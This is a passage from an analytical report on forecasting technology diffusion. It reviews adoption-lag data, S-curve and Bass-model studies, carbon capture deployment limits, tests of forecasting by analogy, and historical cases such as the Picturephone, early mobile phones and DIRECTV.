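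When a forecaster chooses a history to copy, the choice of technology matters more than the choice of country. Technology alone explains 58% of the variation in lags, and country alone explains 28%. Because the two overlap, together they explain 72% and leave 28% unexplained. (The paper's text attributes the unexplained 28% to the overlap, but its table lists it as the residual.) In the 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn, which covered fewer technologies, technology alone explained 66% and country alone explained 30%.

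The calculation identifies each technology only by name, so the 58% reflects everything that differs between, say, solar panels and telephones, including the year when counting began. It therefore isn't evidence for any particular trait.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that a country's rank in adopting one technology is very close to its rank in adopting others. Japan is an exception. It adopted steamships late but took up twentieth-century technologies about as quickly as the United States did.

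### Whether everything now spreads faster

WIPO (2026) contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users in a month, but this compares the telegraph's arrival in many countries with a count of individual users. Adoption lags measure the same thing for every technology, and on average they have shrunk. Worldwide, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention, so a technology invented a century after another arrives in about a third of the time. The year of invention alone explains 47% of the variation in lags.

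In advanced economies, a technology's age explains only 20% of the variation in adoption lag. The lag shrinks by 0.7% a year in those economies, enough to halve it over a century, and by 1.2% a year in developing economies. A good part of the worldwide acceleration therefore comes from poorer countries adopting sooner what richer ones already have. For a forecast about the United States or Germany, knowing a technology's age reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

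Technologies of the same age also differ greatly in how long they take to arrive. Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but solar power took 56 years on average and transplants took 14. Electric cars, mobile phones and personal computers all date from 1973 in these data, but electric cars took 37 years and the other two took 14.

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory device and 4G from a commercial launch, so solar's 56 years include the time engineers spent making the cell worth selling. The electric car's starting date is even more debatable, since Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900. Counting from then would raise its lag from 37 years to about 110.

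The strongest figures for recent acceleration come from technologies invented after 1990, for which the lag shrinks by 5.7% with each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% for older ones. But that group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one service. The sample has 90 estimates, 12 of them from advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about the 12. They also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Operators can often put new equipment on masts they already have, so a short lag for 4G may mostly reflect infrastructure built for earlier networks.

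Another reason to doubt these lags is that they may depend partly on when an agency began to count. Adding each mean lag to its starting date gives an arrival in 1999 for 2G (records begin in 2000), 2008 for 3G (2007), 2011 for 4G (2012) and 2010 for electric cars (2010). The dates match to within a year, though this could be a coincidence.

Intensity of use has not followed the same path. A technology's year of invention explains less than 1% of the worldwide variation in intensity. Among countries that have the technology, developing economies use cars and telephones at roughly a quarter of the intensity of advanced ones, and the internet at a little under half. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones show a wider gap. For 4G, developing economies are at 135% of the advanced-economy level, but that figure again measures network coverage rather than use. These data give a forecaster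 no reason to expect heavy use, even when there is good reason to expect early arrival.

### Which traits go with a steeper curve

To find out what makes adoption fast once a technology has arrived, researchers need the slope of each technology's S-curve and its traits. The *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, contains yearly figures on industrial, agricultural, energy and consumer technologies. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 5,990 national histories of 130 technologies and added traits such as unit size, lifetime and complexity.

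They fitted a logistic curve to each history and took its speed, the coefficient b in the formula given earlier, as their measure. The curve passes 10% of its ceiling when a + bt equals −ln 9 and 90% when it equals ln 9. The climb between those points therefore takes

2 ln 9 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

years. The median speed is 0.16, which makes 27.5 years. It rises from 0.10 for the oldest technology, commercialised in 1743, to 0.61 for the newest, from 2011, which shortens the climb from 44 years to about seven.

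Technologies grew faster if they were small, cheap, short-lived, simple or standardised, or if they needed little material for their price. The most expensive technologies, however, grew somewhat faster than those just below them in price. Technologies that replaced nothing grew faster than those that had to displace an incumbent. The result for unit size agrees with what Wilson, Grubler and colleagues found in a much narrower sample of energy technologies.

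The results for firms fit the theory less well. Technologies that individuals buy spread faster than technologies that firms buy, but this seems to be because consumer goods are cheap. When Greene and colleagues held unit size constant, individuals adopted more slowly than firms. Among technologies that mainly firms adopt, they found no link between speed of adoption and unit size, material use or lifetime. This is weak evidence because the sample was smaller, but it is a reason not to expect a workplace tool to spread quickly just because each copy is small and cheap.

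Greene and colleagues also tested Malhotra and Schmidt's proposal that complexity and customisation work together. Each was separately related to speed, but the combination added nothing significant.

No combination of traits and country characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. A forecaster who knew all the traits in the best model would still have a typical error about 82% (the square root of 0.68) as large as that of a forecaster who knew none of them.

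Marketing researchers have compared products by the coefficients of the Bass model, p for independent adoption and q for imitation. In 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged 213 published applications of the model and got 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. A forecaster with no good reference technology can start from these averages, though they don't show which products will spread faster. In 2004, Van den Bulte and Stremersch found that the ratio of q to p is higher in countries with more unequal incomes. This is hard to explain if q measures only copying, but it makes sense if some of the supposed imitators were waiting until they could afford the product.

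### The technologies that are missing

Almost none of these histories are of technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available adoption data favour products that reached the market and sold. They also kept only the 1,750 of 5,990 histories that a logistic curve fit well, and a technology that rose, stalled and faded is unlikely to fit one.

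The median climb of 27.5 years therefore applies only to technologies that completed it. If half of all comparable inventions never take off, a forecast for a new one should start with a 50% chance that it won't follow an S-curve at all. Speed is also measured relative to each technology's own ceiling, so a product that quickly fills a small niche counts as fast.

Missing records may also exaggerate the acceleration. Governments and firms now track many minor products, whereas the older technologies with surviving statistics tend to be big and radical ones such as railways. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from comparing major old technologies with minor new ones, a possibility Greene and colleagues raise themselves.

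### Setting limits on a technology that barely exists

Climate researchers have gone furthest in using such histories for forecasts, because they need to know how quickly the world could build machines that hardly anybody has built yet. One example is direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air for storage underground. Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, combined the growth of several past technologies with early signs of adoption and ran the results through a model of the energy system. They found that direct air capture could remove up to 4.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century if it grows like solar panels, but as little as 0.2 billion if it grows like natural gas pipelines.

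The choice of reference technology therefore changes the result about 25-fold, and it affects much more than direct air capture. In the slow-growth runs, fossil fuel power stations without carbon capture generate 44% less electricity in 2050 than in the fast-growth runs, because less carbon removal is available to offset their emissions.

Each comparison fits part of a carbon capture system. Factories could make capture machines in repeated units, as they do solar panels, but storing the gas usually needs pipes and wells that builders must plan site by site. Mass production would speed up deployment and site-by-site planning would slow it down, so neither history gives a usable date for the whole system. Considering each part separately might help, because captured carbon dioxide is of no use if nobody can transport or bury it, so the slowest part limits the rest.

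The original HATCH team, led by Gregory Nemet, compared the growth that climate targets require of carbon removal with the growth of 148 past technologies. According to *Two new UW–Madison-led studies inform outlook on scaling of carbon removal technologies* (Jaime, 2023), the required rates were at the high end of the historical range, while company announcements and government targets implied much faster growth. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* similarly describes the companies' long-term goals as fast but not unprecedented. Falling within the historical range is weak reassurance because the range leaves out most failures, so it shows only that some successful technology once grew that fast.

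Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, also count projects that failed. They studied equipment that captures carbon dioxide mainly at power stations and factories. They found that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 never came into operation, compared with 45% for early American nuclear power. If the plans known in 2022 failed at the 88% rate, capacity in 2030 would be 0.07 billion tonnes a year. If those plans doubled and failed at the nuclear rate, it would be 0.37 billion, which they treat as the most that is feasible.

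The carbon capture projections use different evidence for the years after 2030. For the 2030s, they use the yearly growth rates that nuclear, wind and solar power achieved when each had the same share of its market that carbon capture would have. At wind's rate of 30% a year, 0.07 billion tonnes in 2030 grows to about 0.95 billion by 2040. At nuclear's rate of 28%, 0.37 billion tonnes grows to 4.3 billion. After 2040, the projections use the largest yearly additions that the three technologies ever made, relative to market size.

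Matching the share matters because growth rates fall as a technology gets bigger. Solar power grew by 41% a year at the smallest share considered and by 31% at a larger one. Starting from 0.2 billion tonnes, which corresponds to the larger share, growth of 31% a year gives 3 billion tonnes by 2040, while 41% gives more than 6 billion.

Kazlou and colleagues chose nuclear, wind and solar because government policy drove all three, as it would have to drive carbon capture. Sulphur scrubbers would suggest faster growth, since power stations fitted them very quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, and they resemble the capture half of carbon capture and storage. But carbon capture is more complex and more expensive, needs pipelines and storage sites, and may meet more public opposition, so Kazlou and colleagues used scrubbers only to see what the most generous assumptions would allow.

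Even the chosen histories may be too favourable, they add, because energy crises helped nuclear and renewable power spread and no such crisis is pushing carbon capture. Those differences all suggest that carbon capture will grow more slowly than the earlier technologies did, so the histories serve as an upper limit, not a forecast. Only 10% of the climate scenarios they examined stay within that limit. The first of their figures can't be checked against events until 2030.

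### How the seven criteria fare

These datasets bear on some of the criteria and are silent on others.

| Criterion | Relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity, users | Cheap, small units spread faster, but not among technologies that firms buy | Partly supported |
| Capital intensity, suppliers | No separate measure | Untested |
| Network effects | No measure | Untested |
| Replicability | Simple, standardised technologies spread faster; solar panels took 56 years to arrive | Supported, with a large exception |
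| Regulatory chokepoint | A measure of state capacity explains 2% of the variation in speed; no data on approvals | Untested |
| Complementary reorganisation | No data on training, redesign or productivity | Untested |
| Inherited infrastructure | Short lags for successive mobile networks | Consistent, not tested |
| Improvement during diffusion | Each technology has one fixed set of traits, so falling prices do not appear | Untested |

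The evidence on unit size supports the importance of both capital intensity and replicability, but nobody can tell how much it supports each, because small things are usually cheap as well. Greene and colleagues can't separate the effect of a machine's low price on a farmer's decision to buy it from the effect of making identical copies on the factory's costs.

A technology's newness is not among the seven criteria, but it held up well as a predictor. Greene and colleagues found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones of similar size, material use or lifetime. They suggest trade, globalisation and the flow of knowledge between countries as possible reasons. Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened about as quickly before 1950 as after it, so digital networks cannot be the whole explanation. WIPO gives more weight to conditions like trade and knowledge flows than the seven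 criteria do. Its four factors are the technology's traits, information flows, a country's capacity to absorb new methods, and the country's policies.

A technology's age could be an eighth criterion, but it would give forecasters only a rough correction. Scaling electricity's 49-year lag by the worldwide trend gives about 16 years for a technology invented a century later. For the technologies that Fink and colleagues date between 1973 and 1983, the actual lags were 6 years for the internet, 14 for mobile phones and personal computers, 23 for wind power and 37 for electric cars.

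## Tests of forecasting by analogy

Records of past technologies show which traits tend to go with fast diffusion, but not whether a forecaster who must choose a reference technology in advance will choose a useful one. Few researchers have tested this, and the best-known experiment on analogies concerns human conflicts.

### Experts and eight conflicts

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers gave three to six possible outcomes for each conflict and disguised the conflicts that the experts might have recognised.

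Some experts picked an outcome from a list. Others described as many similar cases as they could, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and chose the listed outcome closest to what had happened in that case. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
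| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts who thought of only one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| The same, with direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

Part of the gain came from the fixed rule. A 2004 draft of the paper describes 22 predictions in which experts listed their cases and then chose an outcome that contradicted them. The experts were right in 25% of these, while the rule applied to the same cases would have been right in 45%. When Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that pooled all the cases, accuracy fell to about 40%.

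The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The researchers also did not randomly assign experts to recall one case or two, so those who recalled more may have understood that kind of dispute better. However, experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the others.

Green and Armstrong tested their method only on conflicts, though they expected it to work in other complex situations. A pay dispute can end in only a few ways, and a mediator may have experience of dozens of disputes. Forecasting a technology's diffusion is different because the forecast has to give a level of use for each year, and nobody has lived through dozens of technologies as large as electricity.

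An anecdote from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman is about forecasting how long something will take. He and some colleagues were designing a school curriculum and guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member of the team about similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man knew this history when he made his first guess but had not used it.

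### Twenty-three old products and twenty-one new ones

Goodwin and colleagues ran the most direct test on technologies, using annual American sales of consumer electronics. They split the products at 1995 into 23 older ones, including black-and-white television, fax machines and video recorders, and 21 newer ones, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They fitted the Bass model to each older product using only its sales up to 1995, then used the resulting p (independent adoption) and q (imitation) to forecast the newer ones.

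They measured error as

error = 100 × (average yearly miss) / (average yearly sales)

where the miss is the gap between forecast and actual sales, whichever was larger. Suppose a product sells 1, 3, 5 and 3 million units in its first four years and the forecast was 2, 5, 5 and 2 million. The misses are 1, 2, 0 and 1 million, an average of 1 million. Average sales are 3 million, so the error is 33%. The usual method, which divides each miss by that year's sales, would score the first year as a 100% error only because sales start low.

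| How the forecaster gets p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Bass model fitted to the new product's own sales | 13.7% |
| The best of the 23 older products, known only afterwards | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Regression on the products' features | 53.8% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% |
| The single most similar product | 64.9% |
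| One product picked at random | 69.3% |
| Averages from two published lists of electronics products | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were only slightly more accurate than those based on one drawn at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the coefficients of several products helped more than choosing one product carefully. When the researchers averaged randomly drawn products, the error fell as they added more, but it improved little beyond five or six.

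The first two rows of the table show where the error comes from. Even a Bass curve fitted to the actual sales misses by 13.7%, because real sales are bumpier than the model allows. Forecasting from the best older product instead adds about 16 percentage points of error, and having to choose the product in advance adds another 35. A better method of choosing could not remove all 35 points, because the best of 23 candidates, picked afterwards, did well partly by luck.

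The errors would be larger in practice, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated the total size of each market from the new product's actual sales, which no forecaster would have had. They point out that this favoured every method equally, so the comparison between methods still holds. They also compare their results with a 1967 study of 16 firms, whose forecasts for new consumer products were off by 49% on average. By that rough standard, averaging several older products does about as well as companies did by other means.

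The published averages forecast poorly, partly because they came from older products. Forecasts that start from Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's published averages will therefore probably have large errors too.

### Why similarity failed

The researchers compared products on 13 features taken from earlier studies and a brainstorming session. Nine were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product was portable, recorded pictures, or would be useful to a small business. The others included launch date, market size and price. They measured price as the number of days a person on an average income would have to work to buy the product.

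Sales patterns varied so much within consumer electronics that some of the newer products had values of p and q unlike those of any older one. Goodwin and colleagues also examined a separate list of 54 products in five groups, from farm machinery to medical equipment. They found no significant difference in p or q between the groups once they allowed for launch date, market size and length of record. Knowing that a new product is an electrical appliance therefore does little to help predict how fast it will sell.

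The similarity measure also gave all 13 features the same weight. Two products counted as more alike if both were portable, whether or not portability affects how a product spreads. Irrelevant features could therefore have outweighed the relevant ones.

The imitation rate, q, was also higher for the newer products, even after the researchers adjusted for short sales records, which tend to inflate it. Forecasts based on the older products' features underestimated q by 0.26 on average, and the increase could not have been detected in the sales records available in 1995. In the worked example with p at 0.03, raising q from 0.38 to 0.64 brings the peak of new adoption forward from 6.2 years to 4.6. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and they cite other researchers who attribute the rise to rapidly falling prices.

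Some features did help explain the older products' curves. The more days of work a product cost, the lower its p, so fewer people bought early on their own initiative. In the fitted equation, ten extra days of work cut p by about a third. The value of q was slightly higher for more expensive products, higher for entertainment products, and lower for products that owners soon replaced with a new version.

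These equations explained 63% of the variation in the logarithm of p and 84% of the variation in q among the 23 older products. Yet they forecast the newer products no better than a plain average of all 23. The rise in q is one likely reason. Another is that the researchers chose from up to twelve features with only 23 products, so some of the fit was probably due to chance.

### What this implies for a checklist

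When Goodwin and colleagues chose analogies using thirteen sensible-looking features, their forecasts were not significantly better than forecasts from analogies chosen at random. The seven criteria also look sensible, but nobody has tested them in the same way. Comparing technologies only on the criteria that govern the quantity being forecast is meant to exclude irrelevant similarities. That rule is untested, and Goodwin and colleagues also had reasons for choosing their features.

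The experiment supports one of the seven criteria. Price in days of work measures capital intensity for users, and it was related to early adoption in the direction the threshold theory predicts. The experiment provides almost no evidence on most of the others. The data contained no information on regulation, and few of the products required anybody to reorganise their work, so forecasters could not have compared the products on those two criteria. Both could matter more for technologies that differ widely on them, such as a smartphone and a nuclear plant.

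A forecaster who finds several reference technologies that pass the comparison should therefore use five or six of them instead of searching for the closest. This conflicts with Green and Armstrong's result, in which forecasts based on the closest case did better than forecasts that pooled several. But their experts chose among cases they knew well and forecast a single decision rather than a whole sales curve.

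The rise in q is another reason to prefer recent technologies, though these have short records and may not have peaked yet. In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) suggest estimating how fast q is rising and adjusting older products' values for it, but they knew of nobody who had tried this. After reviewing the research, they also warn that for radical innovations, the chance of finding a product with a similar adoption pattern may be too low for analogy to be worth using.

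People most want an analogy when a product is really new, but the Bass model does not describe the period before such a product's sales take off. For household products of this kind, that period has averaged about ten years, according to studies cited in one review. Bass advised applying the model only once adoption had reached 1 to 3% of its peak level. A forecast by analogy can therefore be right about the shape of a radical product's adoption curve and still be years off, because nobody knows when the curve will begin.

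Forecasts by analogy seem to improve when the forecaster waits for some early data. *An analogical approach to the long term forecasting* (1989) tested whether sales of colour television in some Western European countries could guide forecasts for others. Given the first four or six years of sales, the forecasts for three and five years ahead came close to the best that trend projections of this kind could achieve. This was an easy case because the product was the same, the countries were similar, and the forecaster already knew that colour television had taken off.

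### Checking old forecasts in bulk

Other researchers have collected old predictions and counted how many came true. Few of the predictions were based on analogies, but the counts give an idea of how accurate technology forecasts are in general.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate these forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Steady trends in computing may have made that field easier to forecast.

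Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts on nine attributes, including the field and the type of publication, and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. They also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. A related 2012 report checked 1,055 forecasts and found that six of eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

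Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, looked only at forecasts of ten years or more. She extracted 769 from 16 documents, including United Nations projections and NASA studies, and could check 435. She counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts she checked succeeded.

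| Group | Successes | Forecasts checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Horizon of 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% |
| Horizon of 11–20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% |
| Horizon of more than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

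The success rate seems not to depend on the forecast horizon here, but this is partly because the scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast has to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. The low success rate for expert opinion is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND research institute. Mullins's results may therefore reflect that study as much as expert forecasting in general.

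Her categories don't include forecasting by analogy. The advantage of trends is also of limited use when a technology has only just appeared, because the forecaster has to borrow another technology's trend. Goodwin and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy forecasters lose by doing this.

### Hindsight and famous failures

All these counts depend on someone deciding, years later, whether a prediction came true. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with wide access would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the date it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Anyone who knows how the internet turned out can read the forecast as a success or a failure. In Mullins's sample, 41% of the checked forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation.

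Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Albright's panel, which rated other people's predictions, put Kahn and Wiener below 50%. The forecasts differ, so self-scoring may not explain the whole gap.

Even outsiders using the same scale can disagree. Arb Research, a research company, gave predictions two points if they were clearly right, one if they were ambiguous or nearly right, and none if they were wrong. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore the predictions in an article by Isaac Asimov. The model gave the same score as Arb to only seven of the ten predictions it could match to Arb's, and was generally harsher. Ten predictions are too few to show how common such disagreements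 are.

The choice of which forecasts to score introduces another bias. People remember experts who dismissed a technology that later became enormous, but forget those who rightly dismissed products that no one has heard of since. Collections of famous failed forecasts therefore make scepticism look worse than it was, while collections of famous successes make forecasters look better than they were. Muehlhauser finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on one of these two kinds of collection.

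Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid choosing forecasters because they had been right. He commissioned Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction. Most of the predictions were for 30 years or more ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. Readers disputed some of the scores. For example, Arb marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, although astronauts landed on the moon in 1969.

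Karnofsky calls the overall record fine but admits that he has no benchmark for "fine". How impressive a 50% success rate is depends on how surprising the predictions were. Dan Luu, who scored a different set of well-known futurists in 2022, found far lower rates, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, and concluded that futurists' records are bad. Muehlhauser is unconvinced by the random-guess baselines that Mullins and Fye used, and notes that past forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Without that information, a 50% success rate could reflect well-calibrated predictions made with 50% confidence or overconfident ones made with 90%.

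Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by writing down numbers in advance and agreeing on how to check them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares such forecasts with AI systems' later scores on standard tests. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Nobody had to interpret what the forecasters meant. But these forecasts could be checked within about a year, while forecasts of how a technology spreads can take a decade to check.

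## Telephone, television and internet forecasts compared with what happened

Testing whether the seven criteria would have improved old forecasts requires particular forecasts and the facts each forecaster had at the time, not just a count of how many came true. Four American forecasts about communications are documented well enough for this test. Two are famous failures, which people remember better than quiet successes, so the four cannot show how often forecasters go wrong.

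### The Picturephone

In 1970 AT&T launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, in Pittsburgh. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the company predicted 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but also gives a million for 1980.

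A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephone sets. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* puts the national total at about 100 subscribers in 1973 and fewer by 1977. Other counts run as high as 500, which is 0.5 per cent of the forecast for 1975. Development cost about $500 million. NYU's *The PicturePhone* calls the product the Bell System's first major market failure.

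The telephone was the model for video telephony. *Growth of the Internet* (2001), by AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko, describes video telephony as the industry's repeated attempt to extend its success with voice. In 1970, an ordinary telephone could reach nearly everyone its owner knew, but a Picturephone in Pittsburgh could reach at most 32 other people by video because AT&T had not yet started long-distance Picturephone service. The Picturephone cost about $169 a month, or more than $5 for each person within reach.

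Rohlfs's model of critical mass gives a rough idea of how hard the launch was. In the version set out earlier, a network can sustain itself only if its price is no more than a quarter of what the keenest user would pay if everybody had joined. At $169 a month, Picturephone's keenest user would have had to value the full network at $676 a month or more. AT&T may have been counting on a lower price. NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes the company as saying that with "perhaps one million sets in use" the service might be a billion-dollar business by 1980. That is about $83 a month per set, roughly half the actual charge, and the keenest user would still have had to value the full network at at least $333 a month.

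AT&T knew the price and the number of sets, so a forecaster could have used both criteria in 1970. Neither criterion rules out success, because a large company could have put sets in all its offices and created its own critical mass, much as large banks did with cash machines. But the forecast depended on something like that happening in many places within five years.

It is easier here to misjudge how much existing infrastructure a new technology can use. The Picturephone appeared to run on the telephone network, but each set needed three pairs of wires to the exchange instead of one, and an amplifier every mile. Anyone who looked only at whether homes and offices had telephone lines would have rated it far too highly.

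Price and the lack of people to call may not have been the only obstacles to video telephony. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that prospective users had often been hostile to it, for reasons nobody had fully explained. Video calling has since become ordinary on phones and laptops that people bought for other purposes, often at no extra charge. People may have disliked the idea in 1970, but evidently not enough to avoid it once it cost little and they had others to call.

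### Nine hundred thousand mobile phones

According to the usual account of a famous forecast, given in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million.

The newsletter So What? gives a different account, in which AT&T asked McKinsey about the world market in the early 1980s, and McKinsey pointed to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. Both accounts appeared decades later, and the study does not seem to be public. The newsletter compares the 900,000 with the number of subscribers the world was adding every three days in 1999, so its version may date from around then. Without the study, we can't tell what method McKinsey used or whether it attached conditions that later accounts left out.

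The outcome is much better documented. Coffman and Odlyzko give the number of American subscribers and the industry's revenue for each year. Dividing revenue by subscribers gives a rough estimate of what a subscription cost.

| June of | Subscribers (millions) | Yearly revenue per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0.20 | $1,760 |
| 1990 | 4.37 | $970 |
| 1995 | 28.15 | $620 |
| 2000 | 97.04 | $510 |

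The United States had 890,000 subscribers by June 1987, so if the forecast was for that country, subscriptions reached the predicted level about thirteen years early. Revenue per subscriber fell by 71% before adjusting for inflation, partly because calls became cheaper and partly because new subscribers used the service less.

Fortune's *Mobile phones* (1984) gives a price of $2,500 for a phone, or $4,000 for a truly portable one. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known how fast prices would fall, but did know that electronic components had been getting smaller and cheaper for two decades. Nearly all the faults attributed to the phones (weight, batteries, cost) were the kind that cheaper electronics tend to fix. The forecast total of 900,000 in 2000, about 0.3% of the American population, makes sense only if those faults went unfixed for twenty years.

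Mobile phones also used the existing telephone network. The first person with one could call every telephone in the country, so adoption did not depend on reaching a critical mass of users.

Other criteria pointed towards slow adoption. Companies had to build masts, users faced a high initial cost, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, had to allot the channels. It had allotted few before. According to a history published by Telenor, the Norwegian telephone company, the Bell System asked for more frequencies in 1947, and in 1949 the FCC released a few more channels and gave half of them to other companies. The shortage of channels was a large part of the reason those early mobile services stayed small, and a forecast based on their history would have suggested a tiny market. Cellular systems remove much of the shortage by reusing the same channels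 in many small areas.

Because the criteria conflicted, a forecaster following the rule in 1980 could not have predicted when mass adoption would come or derived the figure of 109 million. The criteria would only have made it hard to defend a confident forecast of a tiny market.

Forecasters continued to underestimate demand for cellular service after it had started elsewhere. Telecom, Australia's national operator, launched its service in 1987 and expected 200,000 users within ten years. It passed 250,000 in 1991.

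### Satellite television and the cable analogy

Satellite television is the only one of the four cases in which forecasters openly used a reference technology and wrote down a sales curve in advance. In 1992 Frank Bass and his co-authors forecast five years of American subscriptions to DIRECTV, which was due to launch in 1994. They combined what potential customers said they would buy with the adoption pattern of cable television, which managers had chosen as the reference technology.

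In *DIRECTV* (2001), Bass and his co-authors later compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and called it "quite good". Schaeffler (2000), in *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth*, counts about 12 million satellite subscribers on 1 January 2000, or 12% of homes with television after 69 months. DIRECTV had 70% of these subscribers, roughly 8.4 million.

Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, written around the launch, reports that media analysts expected 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000. Those forecasts were too low by between a sixth and a third, a fairly small error for a new product.

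The success is weak evidence for forecasting by analogy. Goodwin and colleagues point out that only five observations tested the forecast. All five came from the early part of the curve, where a wrong guess about the peak would be hard to detect. The forecast also multiplied two estimates, the size of the market and the share of it that had subscribed by each year. A total of 10 million subscribers could be half of a market of 20 million or 40% of a market of 25 million. An accurate total therefore does not establish that cable's curve was the right one.

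The criteria do support the managers' preference for cable over colour television. Households that wanted colour had to buy an expensive new set, whereas cable and satellite companies sold monthly subscriptions that worked with their existing set. Satellite customers also needed a dish, which by 1999 cost $232 on average to install, including equipment, according to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*.

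However, some of the differences between satellite and cable favored satellite, and others favored cable. A satellite covers the whole country at once, while cable companies had to wire one street after another. But cable customers did not need a dish, and they got their local stations. Satellite companies generally could not offer local broadcast networks in most areas until the law changed in late 1999, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. Because these differences conflict, someone applying the rule strictly would have rejected cable as a reference technology and lost a forecast that worked.

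The criteria would have been more useful in ruling out the history that looked closest, that of the large satellite dishes that appeared in American gardens around 1980. Their market never took off, which *Digital satellite systems vs. cable* attributes to their cost and the cable industry's control of programming. The new dishes were 18 inches across and much cheaper, and the Cable Act of 1992 forced cable networks to sell their programmes to competitors on equal terms. Both causes of the earlier failure were therefore disappearing when Bass and his co-authors made their forecast.

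### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* cited experts who believed that one billion people might be connected to the internet by 2005, up from 100 million. It also repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic, that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

The forecast of internet users was about right. NetValley reproduces counts of 147 million people online in September 1998 and 513 million in August 2001, and the total reached roughly a billion in 2005.

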